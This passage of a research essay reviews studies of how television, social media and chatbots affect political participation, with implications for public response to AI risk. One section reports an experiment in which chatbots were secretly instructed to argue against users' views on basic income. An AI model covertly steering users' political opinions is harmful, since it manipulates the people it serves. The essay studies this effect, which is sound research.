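One possible explanation is that entertainment made viewers less inclined to protest while the news showed them that protest was working, and the two effects cancelled out. On 9 October 1989 at least 100,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces withdrew. According to Time, dissidents secretly filmed the march and smuggled the tape to West German stations, whose news programmes East Germans could watch. Grdešić (2014), in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, found that protest tended to rise with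 West German coverage of it during the first phase of the revolution. But a growing movement would attract more coverage even if the coverage had no effect. News from Leipzig could also reach people without Western television by word of mouth, which would shrink any difference between counties. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018), in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied the East German uprising of June 1953 and concluded that social ties probably played an important part in spreading it. If so, a product that weakened those ties might do more to prevent protest than one that only cheered people up.

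### The same channels carried news

West German television also helped East Germans notice things their government was hiding. *Sometimes less is more* (Gläßel and Paula, 2020) combines 17,551 ratings of East German state news, taken from weekly surveys, with daily records of West German news coverage. The ratings date from 1989, when the state was falsifying events heavily. Viewers who could see the Western version strongly disapproved of the state's, and people without access to it had less chance of noticing the falsification. Whatever effect the entertainment programmes had, West German news was damaging trust in state news, the regime's main means of persuasion.

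Pollution is a closer parallel to AI risk, because people had to learn about the danger before they could object to it. East German media censored the subject, while Western channels reported on it. *Fog or smog?* (Hartmann, 2026) found that people who could receive those channels worried more about the environment and were more likely to join environmental organizations. They also sent local authorities more complaint letters about pollution, and after reunification their regions gave the Green Party more votes in the first two federal elections. An earlier version of the study reports that the effect on Green votes had disappeared by the second half of the 1990s. The findings still cover three of the four stages of response capacity, since people noticed a danger, gave it priority and acted on it. They did so under a dictatorship and with a medium they valued mainly for its entertainment.

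Later work casts some doubt on the finding about loyalty. Using survey data, Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2020) report in *Media's role in the making of a democrat* that East Germans with access to Western television were less loyal to the regime and had more social capital. In the decade after reunification, municipalities that had had access gave fewer votes to extremist parties of the left and right. A 2017 version of the paper also found that turnout tended to be higher there. Hartmann, in *Mixed Signals from the West*, finds that people who had grown up with the channels left school 0.41 years earlier on average and showed less interest in politics after reunification. All of these studies rely on more or less the same accident of geography, yet they disagree about how Western television affected political engagement. Kern and Hainmueller's result is supported by exit visas and archives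 as well as a survey, so it remains good evidence that entertainment can make people more content with a government, though it is not strong enough to treat as settled.

### From scarcity to abundance

East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas or nightclubs, and its own television was dull and full of propaganda, so two good channels from the West made an evening at home much better. Someone in a rich democracy who downloads one more app already has more entertainment than they could ever watch, so the app probably adds much less contentment. If so, the East German estimate is closer to an upper limit on the effect of social media feeds than to a forecast of it.

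The experiment can't show whether television displaces other activities. Friehe, Müller and Neumeier (2017), in *Media content's role in the making of a democrat*, argue that people with and without Western channels spent similar amounts of time watching television but watched different programmes. Italy's commercial channels provide better evidence of what happens when a new kind of television arrives in a democracy.

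Contentment also has different political effects under a dictatorship. East Germans had few ways to put pressure on their government, and those who stopped wanting to leave gave up one of them. In a democracy, people can be satisfied with their system of government and still vote for strict rules on AI. East Germans also chose between censored and uncensored sources under conditions very different from today's. A later experiment with students in Beijing is better evidence on whether people seek out political news when entertainment is a click away.

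AI companions may fit the East German case better than feeds do. Entertainment is abundant in rich countries, but some people there lack affection and company. If a companion relieves a real shortage, as ARD and ZDF did, any pacifying effect should be largest among lonely users and small among people who already have many friends.

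## Commercial television and civic participation in Italy and elsewhere

Italy is a closer match to engagement-maximizing technology than East Germany, because its new channels sold advertising and arrived in a democracy. Only the state broadcaster, RAI, could legally broadcast television until 1976, when the Constitutional Court allowed private stations, but only local ones. From 1980 the businessman Silvio Berlusconi got round that limit by having local stations across the country show the same programmes at the same time. By 1984 he owned three such channels, whose parent company later became Mediaset.

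In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) examined the programme schedules for 1983 to 1987. Light entertainment filled 63% of Mediaset's airtime and films another 27%. RAI gave 34% of its airtime to news and 22% to educational programmes. Mediaset also broadcast for about 16 hours a day, whereas RAI's channels were still off the air for much of the morning and night.

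About half of Italians could receive a good Mediaset signal in 1985, and 98% could by the end of 1990. Mediaset introduced news programmes only in 1991, so towns that got the channels early had a few extra years of entertainment but no extra years of Mediaset news. Berlusconi founded his party, Forza Italia, in December 1993 and won the election three months later. He almost certainly did not choose transmitter locations in the early 1980s to help the party, and most of the transmitters came with local stations he bought.

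### How terrain identifies the effect

The early transmitters mostly served large, prosperous places, so simply comparing towns with strong and weak signals would mislead. Durante and colleagues therefore calculated both the actual strength of the best Mediaset signal in each of about 8,000 municipalities in 1985 and the strength it would have had with no hills in the way. Two towns equally far from equally powerful transmitters have the same hypothetical signal, but a ridge may leave one of them with a weaker actual signal. The estimate comes from such differences between towns in the same electoral district and local labour market, with adjustments for altitude, ruggedness, income and education.

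After these adjustments, signal strength in 1985 was not significantly related to how towns voted in any national election from 1976 to 1992. The main result also barely changes in municipalities with fewer than 10,000 people, which were too small for anyone to target. The researchers had no local viewing figures, so they estimate the effect of good Mediaset reception. The effect on people who watched it was presumably larger.

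### A small effect on votes that lasted

In the 1994 election, Forza Italia's share of the vote was 0.85 percentage points higher where the 1985 signal was one standard deviation stronger. To estimate the total effect, Durante and colleagues reason as follows:

1. By 1990, towns that Mediaset reached before 1985 had received it for about seven years on average, and the others for about four.
2. If the three extra years account for the 0.85 points, each year added 0.28 points.
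3. The average Italian had access for five and a half years during the 1980s, so entertainment television added about 0.28 × 5.5 = 1.54 points in all.

This figure assumes that every year of access has the same effect, and that a standard deviation of signal is equivalent to the gap between early and late towns. Neither assumption is certain. If the figure is right and the lost votes had gone to the main rival coalition, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 district seats the two coalitions contested.

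The advantage lasted through five elections, at 0.7 to 1.0 points each time, and disappeared in 2013. That year, the towns with early access gave about half a point more to the Five Star Movement, a new party that was hostile to Berlusconi and that Italians generally saw as leaning left. Adjusting for broadband access hardly changes this result.

The two parties had populism in common. In surveys, people in places with a stronger early signal were 6 percentage points more likely to agree that politicians only want your vote, but no more likely to oppose abortion or same-sex marriage. In AEA's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), Durante suggests that television accustomed people to the simple language that populists use. Berlusconi used a higher share of common words in his television appearances than other leaders did, but people who never watched his channels also find plain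 speech easier to follow.

### Children and pensioners

The effect on votes came almost entirely from two age groups. A stronger signal raised the probability of voting for Forza Italia by 7.8 percentage points among people who were under 10 in 1985, and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older. It had no detectable effect on people between those ages.

Durante and colleagues attribute this to heavy viewing, since children and retired people watched the most television. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a 1983 survey people aged 10 to 24 watched slightly more than those aged 55 and over (3.1 hours a day compared with 3.0), yet Mediaset had no visible effect on the younger group's votes.

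Older viewers seem to have become loyal to Mediaset's channels. Once Mediaset introduced news, people who had been 55 or older in 1985 were 17 percentage points more likely to rely on it for news if they lived where the early signal was stronger. Its news strongly favoured Berlusconi, its owner. Early access did not make people rate Berlusconi himself any higher, but their loyalty to the channels still gave him an audience. An AI company could gain similar influence if people who enjoyed its chatbot began to rely on it for news about AI.

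The changes were deeper among people exposed as children. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation stronger signal on adults, by their age in 1985.

| Outcome in adulthood | Under 10 | 10–24 | 25–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeracy score (average 253) | −16.8 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| Literacy score (average 256) | −12.6 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
| Interested in politics (percentage points) | −14.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 |
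| Member of a voluntary association (percentage points) | −10.5 | +1.3 | −3.8 |

For those under 10, the effects are roughly a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation, but the estimates are imprecise. The fall in membership could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 points, and the literacy result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers assigned people a signal based on where they lived when surveyed, up to 28 years later, so anyone who had moved may be in the wrong group.

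Military records avoid most of this problem because Italian men took a psychological test at about 18. Among 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978, a stronger signal lowered the average score by only 0.02 to 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. The effect was larger at the bottom, where the share of men scoring too low to serve (2.4% overall) rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. These data make it more credible that the channels did some harm to children's cognitive development, but they also suggest the harm to a typical child was small.

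Evidence from Norway is similar. Cable television brought commercial channels to some municipalities before others, and *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion* (Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, 2017) used this difference in timing to study the channels' effects. Boys with more exposure had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. Durante and colleagues cite this work in arguing that entertainment harms children by crowding out more demanding activities such as reading and studying.

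### Did television empty Italy's associations?

If television displaced civic activity, adults who got new channels should have spent fewer evenings at meetings. The Italian evidence for this is weak. Membership was 3.8 points lower among people who were 25 to 44 in 1985, a difference just short of statistical significance, and their interest in politics did not fall. The clear effects are on people who had not yet formed civic habits when the channels arrived.

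In 1981, before most of Mediaset's expansion, the number of voluntary associations counted in the census was unrelated to the strength of the signal a town later received. Over the next two decades associations multiplied everywhere, from about one per thousand residents to roughly three, though some of the increase may reflect better counting. A one-standard-deviation stronger signal reduced that growth by about a sixth, so associations in towns with early access still multiplied, but more slowly than they otherwise would have.

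If entertainment does its civic damage mainly in childhood, the political effects take a long time to appear. Italians who had been under 10 in 1985 made up 3% of voters in 1994 and 14% in 2006. A product that children began using today would have little effect through this route on government decisions about AI in the next few years, but it could have a much larger effect on decisions in the 2040s.

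### American television replaced newspapers and radio

Italy's new channels joined an existing state service, whereas in the United States television itself was new. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used the uneven timing of its arrival there to study turnout. Commercial broadcasting began in 1941, but the war halted construction of new stations. Regulators froze new licences from 1948 to 1952 because neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. Some counties therefore got television ten years before others. Once it arrived, it spread quickly, and by 1950 the average household with a set was watching for more than four and a half hours a day.

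The earliest stations were in the largest and richest cities, where turnout might have changed anyway, but their signals also reached farming counties up to about 100 miles away. Gentzkow could therefore compare rural counties that got television early, because they happened to be near a big city, with similar counties that got it late.

Each year of television lowered turnout in midterm congressional elections by about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate for presidential years was about 0.07 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the preferred model, television had lowered midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points by 1970, about half of the 11-point fall between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century. Other reasonable models give estimates from 4.1 to 9.5 points, and Gentzkow advises a great deal of caution about the size. Even the lowest estimate is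 better evidence than Putnam had that television reduced participation, though it concerns only voting.

The difference between midterm and presidential elections suggests why turnout fell. Early television carried little political news, and most of that was national. Until 1963, the evening news on CBS and NBC lasted fifteen minutes. A typical local station scheduled half an hour of news and spent twenty minutes of it on sport and weather. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among people who had voted for a House candidate, those with television were 34 points less likely to be able to name one.

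The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't rule out that people in those counties already knew less. Gentzkow therefore also looked at stations whose areas contain many congressional districts. These stations can give each race only a little coverage, so television should reduce turnout more in those areas. It did in midterm elections, but the number of districts made no difference in presidential years. The number of districts also failed to predict who could name a candidate, which leaves a gap in the argument.

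The same pattern appeared when a strike shut down Pittsburgh's local newspapers for eight months in 1992 while television continued as usual. According to research that Gentzkow cites, residents knew less about their House race than people in a similar county nearby, but just as much about the presidential race.

Losing local news in this way would probably do limited damage to awareness of AI risk, which is a national and international subject. It would do more damage to public pressure on state legislatures, if voters who have heard of the danger don't know who represents them or what bills are pending.

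### Fewer meetings but no more corruption in Indonesia

The clearest evidence that television displaces community meetings comes from Indonesia. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, compared villages whose reception differed because of mountains and the uneven spread of private television. Villagers with better reception spent more time watching television and listening to the radio. On the island of Java, each additional channel a village could receive lowered the number of community groups by about 7% and attendance at their meetings by about 10%. People also reported trusting one another less. The effects on participation were particularly strong for local government activities and informal savings groups.

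This is displacement much as Putnam described it, and unlike in Italy, it appeared among adults. Olken checked whether this displacement made local government worse. The villages were building roads with World Bank money, and residents held meetings to oversee the work. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), fewer people attended these meetings where reception was better, but just as many spoke, and the meetings covered the same number of problems. Olken also found no effect on corruption in the road projects.

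One explanation is that the people who stopped coming had mostly sat and listened, while the few who asked questions still came. If so, attendance can fall a good deal before a community loses any oversight. The result may not apply to AI, though. A handful of determined neighbours is enough to monitor a village road, and they can see whether the gravel has arrived. A national campaign for AI laws depends more on numbers, because legislators want to know how many voters care. Its members also can't easily inspect what an AI company is doing.

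### Why the results differ

Television lowered turnout in the United States but not in Italy. In all six Italian elections from 1994 to 2013, the estimated effect of early access on turnout was slightly positive, and in 2013 it was significant. At least three differences could explain this. Italians who watched Mediaset could still watch RAI's news, whereas Americans gave up newspapers and radio for television, which covered less politics. The Italian elections were national, and American television also had little effect on turnout in national elections. Finally, the Italian estimates compare towns with more and fewer years of access, so they can't detect a fall in turnout that affected every town equally.

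Radio also filled people's evenings with entertainment, but in the 1930s it raised turnout in elections for state governor, according to research by David Strömberg that Gentzkow discusses. Radio carried more political coverage than early television, and people could listen while reading a newspaper. So hours of use are a poor guide to a product's civic effect. A feed that includes a fair amount of news may have an effect closer to radio's, while a companion that talks only about the user's day may be closer to Mediaset.

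Television's content does not fully explain its effects either. Durante and colleagues note that another study found a moderately positive effect of 1950s television on American children's test scores, although little of what those children watched was educational. Some of them may have had less stimulating things to do without television, whereas the same programs could hurt a child who would otherwise be reading.

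### Different votes or weaker government?

None of these studies measures how a government responded to a danger. The Italian one shows that entertainment changed whom some people voted for. Populist voters may distrust scientists who warn about AI, but they may equally distrust the companies that build it. Someone who thinks politicians only want votes might readily believe that an AI company has bought their support.

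Lower turnout doesn't necessarily reduce pressure on politicians either. Suppose that 60 out of every 100 adults vote, and that 24 of them, or 40%, want strict laws on AI. If television keeps 5 voters at home and 2 of them wanted strict laws, 22 of the remaining 55 still do, which is again 40%. The pressure falls only if the people who drop out cared more than average about AI risk, or if they would also have written letters and joined campaigns. In the American estimates, television's effect was largest in counties where turnout was most sensitive to how close a race was, which suggests that it mostly kept marginal voters at home. Such people seem less likely than most to have led a campaign.

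## Whether people seek political information when it is easy to get

East Germans who turned on a West German channel to watch films also saw its reports on pollution, because the channel carried both. Online, people can watch films without ever opening a news site, so noticing a danger, the first stage of response capacity, depends more on whether they seek out news.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship: 1984 or Brave New World?*, Chen and Yang (2019) tested whether censorship works because people can't get forbidden information or, as Huxley feared, because they don't want it. They gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months.

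### Free access in Beijing

China's "Great Firewall" blocks many foreign websites, including those of the New York Times and the BBC. In 2015 students could get round it with tools that cost at most $25 a month, but about four in five of those who joined a study did not use one. According to the study's longer working paper, Chen and Yang (2018), the researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities and followed the 331 who already used such a tool as a benchmark. They gave a random two thirds of the other students a free subscription to one of the best tools available. Separately, they chose a random two thirds of these non-users to receive four months of encouragement to read foreign news, whether or not they had the free tool, which made four experimental groups. The final survey in April 2017 was completed by 1,372 students, and dropout did not differ by group.

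For the first two months, the encouragement came as newsletters that described blocked news sites and explained how their coverage differed from Chinese coverage. For the next two, students received four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. They could find the answers on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. The tool logged every visit to a foreign website, as stated in its user agreement.

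Access alone changed almost nothing. Despite six reminders, only 53% of the students who were given just the tool activated it. The researchers also raffled off premium accounts on Youku, a Chinese video streaming service, and 86% of the winners activated theirs within a week. Fewer than 5% of the tool's active users visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. Active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, led by Google and YouTube. Some may have come across politics on social media, where encryption hid what they read. But their browsing time did not rise when censored events were in the news, and it probably would have if they had been following those events.

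The newsletters made no visible difference either. Reading began with the quizzes, when students who had both the tool and the encouragement averaged 5.6 minutes a week on the New York Times. For the remaining 14 months, after the payments stopped, encouraged students who had activated the tool read the paper for 4.4 minutes a week more than those who had only been given access, enough to skim one article each weekday. A few heavy readers can't explain the average, since the median encouraged student read for 6.0 minutes a week and the median student with access alone read for 0.4. The encouraged students also read more when there was more to learn. Their reading time rose to two and a half times its usual level in the week when newspapers published the Panama Papers, a leak of records about offshore companies.

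### Low demand that a small payment could raise

Chen and Yang think most students had underestimated what foreign news would tell them. If fear of the authorities or a settled lack of interest in politics had kept students away, they should have stopped reading when the money ran out. At the start, students who did not use a tool expected to learn less than existing users did from a foreign report on a story they already knew. After the encouragement, those with access rated foreign reports more highly and were willing to pay a third more for a tool. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of them paid to renew it, while fewer than 1% of students in the control group bought one. Some of the renewals were probably for Google or entertainment.

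On this account, low demand sustains itself because students who think a source is worthless never try it and so never learn otherwise. The experiment can't rule out simpler explanations, such as habit, but under any of them the students' original indifference could change.

In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang concludes that "We need to tell people where to look." His results suggest that this is not enough. For two months, newsletters directed students to the information, but the students did not go to it. However, every encouraged student received the newsletters before the quizzes, so it is unknown whether the quizzes would have worked as well without them.

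The result counts somewhat against the idea that entertainment crowds out serious information. Encouraged students had the same access to YouTube as the others, and the active users among them spent nearly as long on foreign websites, 69 minutes a day, but they still read the news. The experiment did not vary how much entertainment students had, so it can't show whether less entertainment would have changed how much news they read. It does show that people with abundant entertainment can keep a lasting interest in political news, at least when the news takes only a few minutes a week.

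### What the reading changed

By the end, students with both access and encouragement correctly answered, on average, 0.9 more of seven questions about recent censored events than the other students. They did no better on events that Chinese media had covered. They were also more likely to have heard of past protests, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement, but no more likely to say they had heard of a protest the researchers had invented.

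These students' opinions also changed. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9% in 2017, 0.9 percentage points less than the others expected, and their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher than the 21.1% among the others. Encouragement without the tool had almost no effect, so the changes came from the reading. Although these students were better informed, their forecasts for the Shanghai stock market were slightly less accurate.

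These students talked about politics more with other students, but they didn't report more protesting or voting in local elections. These measures are a weak test in Beijing of whether knowledge leads to action, because fewer than 5% of the students had ever joined a protest. Applying to a foreign university is also something a person can do alone.

Little of the knowledge spread. Across eleven censored events, a student who read foreign news and knew about an event raised a roommate's chance of answering a question about it correctly by an average of 12.7 percentage points. Chen and Yang suggest several reasons. Raising a sensitive subject may feel risky, and people who haven't heard of an event can't ask about it. Informed students also tended to assume that everyone else already knew. People who follow AI risk closely could easily make the same mistake and overestimate how much their friends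 have heard.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if every student got the same treatment, using a true-or-false style question about the Panama Papers. Guessing gives a 50% chance of being right, so the share of correct answers overstates knowledge. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses, a score of 65% correct means that 30% know it, because half of the other 70% guess correctly. The last column shows the share who know the answer after this correction.

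| Situation | Correct answers | Share who know |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 65% | 30% |
| Free access for all | 68% | 36% |
| Free access and encouragement for all | 98% | 96% |

About half of the simulated gain comes from roommates sharing information with one another, which happens more when informed students are spread across more rooms. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, though it probably would.

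AI risk differs from these events because democracies don't censor information about it. Someone in London or Chicago has always been able to find out whether reporting on AI is worth reading, so a few paid quizzes might have less effect there. The participants were also students at selective universities, who may be unusually curious. It is safer to generalize the first result, that making information available does not mean people will look at it.

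### How often people ask chatbots about politics

Chatbots make political information even easier to get. They can explain a bill in plain words and answer follow-up questions, and most people who would use one for this already have one open for something else.

People seldom use AI chatbots to seek political information. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from three public collections, covering 2023 to 2025, and found that 3.9% involved politics. The share was 3.3% in the largest collection, which covers public ChatGPT services, and 18.7% among conversations that users had chosen to share by link. None of the collections is a representative sample of users, and the definition of politics is broad enough to include questions about how a welfare benefit works. Elections and voting accounted for 4.8% of the political conversations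 in the largest collection, or about one in 600 of all its conversations.

When people did raise politics with a chatbot, 64.7% of their messages were requests for information or explanation, and only 9.4% were opinion or argument. Zu notes that Meta put political content at about 6% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020, and later at under 3%. By share, chatbot conversations are therefore no less political than a feed, but a feed shows people political posts they did not ask for.

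More recent figures are similar. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot to use in August and September 2026, and paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week. Only 0.74% of the 202,521 conversations concerned that autumn's midterm elections, although the participants were more politically engaged than the average voter. The paper also cites a count by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for the last week of September. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of Claude's American conversations, and politics or social issues of any kind in 5.75%.

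Chatbots look much more important as sources of political information in surveys. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). Of the chatbot users, 32%, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot before the election to look up political information relevant to their vote. When asked separately about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9% of respondents named chatbots, 36% social media and 54% television.

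Both kinds of figure can be right because one counts people and the other counts conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot before an election, and 32 of them each ask one political question. Then 32% of users have sought political information, but only 32 of 5,000 conversations, or 0.64%, are political. The share of people is more useful for judging whether people will notice a danger, since one good answer may be enough to alert someone. The share of conversations is probably a better measure of whether they will keep a subject in mind over months.

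A survey of more than 2,000 British adults found that people are increasingly turning to AI for political information, according to LSE's *How AI is shaping elections* (2026). XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* puts the share who do so in that survey at 20.3%, up from 9% in 2024. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use of chatbots for news worldwide at 10%, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% of people call them their main source.

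The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news get some of it from chatbots, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. If chatbots mainly help people who already follow the news, they could raise average knowledge about AI risk without reaching many of the people who are unaware of that risk.

### How well chatbots inform people who do ask

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran a trial with 1,147 British adults. Each person rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of the four subjects, chosen at random, and rated the claims again. Some had to use a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and others a search engine.

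Doing research with a chatbot or with search made people believe true claims more and false ones less, and the two methods worked about equally well. On the scale of the statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true and false claims by 0.26. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and search users in about 20. In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to flatter the user's existing views. Neither instruction detectably changed the results.

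This trial is good evidence against the fear that learning about politics from a chatbot leaves people misinformed. The models it used are now old, and current ones are more capable and can search the web. But the researchers told everyone what to look up, so the trial doesn't show whether people would look it up on their own, and most people don't. It also covered topics, such as climate change, in which AI companies have no obvious stake, so it can't show whether chatbots are too reassuring about AI, which a company might have reasons to want.

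The political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues built a chatbot for people whom political information usually doesn't reach. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) points out that voting-advice tools, which match a user's opinions with party positions, tend to attract people who are already engaged. Across three experiments, Sevi's team instead invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party. The largest experiment took place close to the 2024 American election. The chatbot asked what people cared about and drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides, which reduced the risk of invented facts.

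Macdonald (2026) reports that participants' knowledge of where the parties stood rose by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on other issues. The chatbot had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Sevi suggests that American politics may be too polarized for young people to want to join a side, however much they know. For AI risk, the difference in learning between issues may matter more, because the chatbot taught people most about what already concerned them. Someone who had never thought about AI would probably have learned little about the parties' positions on it.

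### What makes people ask

A chatbot could in principle raise a subject itself, and Velez and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to study this. For eight weeks, they instructed the chatbots of 1,422 participants to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. They chose the subject partly because it fits easily into talk about jobs, money or automation.

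The chatbot found few openings. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of participants had seen it do so. Over the full eight weeks, opinions shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation openly devoted to the subject. Participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were a little less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted its chatbot to warn people about AI would have the same trouble finding openings, although users might resent a warning less than an argument against their own views.

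Changing the home page did help. In the sixth and seventh weeks, the researchers added suggested questions about money and the economy, and an economics story in each user's daily news digest. By the end of the eighth week, the share of participants who had encountered basic income had risen from a third to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another eleven weeks. Everyone in the study got the new features at the same time, so there was no comparison group, but the jump was abrupt. As in Beijing, a small outside prompt led people to a subject they had not looked for themselves.

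Major events may also prompt people to seek political information, but less reliably than one might expect. Zu found that after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election, Americans' political conversations with chatbots became more opinionated and emotional but not substantially more frequent. An AI disaster might likewise do more to anger people who already talk about AI than to get other people asking about it.

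This evidence gives some reason for optimism that chatbots can inform people about AI risk, but less that people will ask. A capable chatbot can help anyone who asks, and nothing in these studies suggests that people are incapable of becoming interested. It is still unclear what makes them ask. None of the experiments varied how much time people spent on engagement-maximizing products, so they don't show whether heavy use makes people ask less. A few suggested questions on a home page did change what people talked about, which suggests that design matters. On a commercial chatbot, the company that makes the AI chooses those questions.

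## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Researchers in several countries have paid people to give up Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks, and if anything, those people became less active in politics. If engagement-maximizing products reduced political participation, quitting should have made them more active. Americans who left Facebook before the 2020 election posted about politics less, signed fewer petitions, knew less about the news and were no more likely to vote.

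*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these deactivation studies, which ran two experiments in parallel. One had 19,857 Facebook users and the other had 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had been spending more than 15 minutes a day on the platform.

### How the 2020 experiment worked

Meta, which owns both platforms, put invitations in users' feeds. People who clicked said whether they would give up the platform for one week for $25, and for six weeks for $150. From those who were willing, the researchers picked a random 27% to leave for six weeks and had the rest, the control group, leave for one. Having both groups leave at first made their experience of the trial similar, which lowers the risk that one group drops out more or guesses what the researchers hope to find. The researchers compared the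 groups over the remaining five weeks, up to election day.

On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the six-week group used the platform despite the offer of payment to stay off it, compared with roughly 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues correct for this much as Kern and Hainmueller did with East German television, using the random offer as the instrument. Their figures therefore estimate the effect of not using the platform at all, compared with using it as much as the control group did.

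About 10.6 million people received the Facebook invitation, and only one in 530 ended up in the analysis. Those who did were more liberal than the average user and more engaged with civic content. Weighting corrects for the measured differences, but perhaps not for whatever makes a person willing to quit for $150.

Meta paid for the study, and some of its employees are co-authors. The academics had the final say over the analysis, registered their plan before receiving the data, and had an agreement that Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who said that Meta "set the agenda" but that the studies are rigorous. It therefore seems fair to trust the numbers while keeping in mind that Meta helped choose the questions.

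### Less political activity, the same turnout

The table gives the effects of leaving in standard deviations, except for turnout. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. Only the two falls in participation are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | near 0 (−0.028 to 0.050) |
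| Gap in feeling between own party and the other | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Gap between the parties on issues | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | within ±0.04 | within ±0.04 |
| Turnout | within ±1.6 percentage points | within ±1.6 percentage points |

The participation measure counts how many of six activities people reported doing: attending a protest or rally, donating, signing an online petition, trying to convince someone how to vote, posting political messages and talking about politics. If its standard deviation were 1.5 activities (an invented figure), the Facebook effect would be equivalent to one person in four doing one fewer activity. The decline remains under worst-case assumptions about who dropped out of the study.

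Most of the drop is in online posts and petitions, and part of that is nearly automatic, since people who are off Facebook can't post there. How much this weakens a society's ability to respond depends on what the posts and petitions would have achieved. One more angry post may have very little influence on a legislator, but the trial doesn't measure this.

The displacement claim predicts that people will put the time they get back into other kinds of civic life. Users whose phones the researchers tracked had been spending about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. Those who left spent about 11 of those minutes on Instagram, other social apps and news apps. That left about half an hour a day for everything else, or nearly 19 hours over the five weeks. Yet the researchers found no detectable change in political donations or in turnout, which they checked against state voting records. The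 claim is mainly about heavy users, and participation fell more among heavier Facebook users.

This is decent evidence against displacement, but the trial's timing is a serious limitation. It ran in the autumn of 2020, when the pandemic had closed or shrunk many of the places where people might have spent a free evening on politics. The same trial in a normal year might have found more people attending political meetings.

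### News, rumours and mood

The small change in overall knowledge combines two opposing effects. People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 standard deviations, a bit under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. For example, they were less likely to know that undercover agents had foiled a militia's plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They didn't make up the loss from other sources. People who left either platform reported getting political information about 25 times a week, compared with 26 in the control group, and they also got less of it from television and online news outlets.

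They may also have become better at rejecting misinformation. The improvement was 0.042 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. For example, people off Facebook were less likely to believe the false story that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots. If an AI system caused a serious accident, Facebook users would probably be more likely than people who had quit to hear about it and to believe something false about it.

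The estimated drop in hostility between the parties is harder to interpret. This hostility has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the Facebook estimate equals about a year and a half of growth. Allcott and colleagues rightly call that small relative to the long-term trend, but reversing eighteen months of growth with a five-week break would still be worthwhile. The confidence interval runs from no effect to twice the estimate.

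People who left Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram. People over 35 seem to account for the Facebook effect, and women under 25 for the Instagram one. Among heavy Facebook users, leaving also increased belief in the election's legitimacy. If the two platforms affected people's mood at all, they made it worse. This is more like fragmentation than pacification, which would require the platforms to keep people content, so that those who left felt worse.

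### Other elections and other apps

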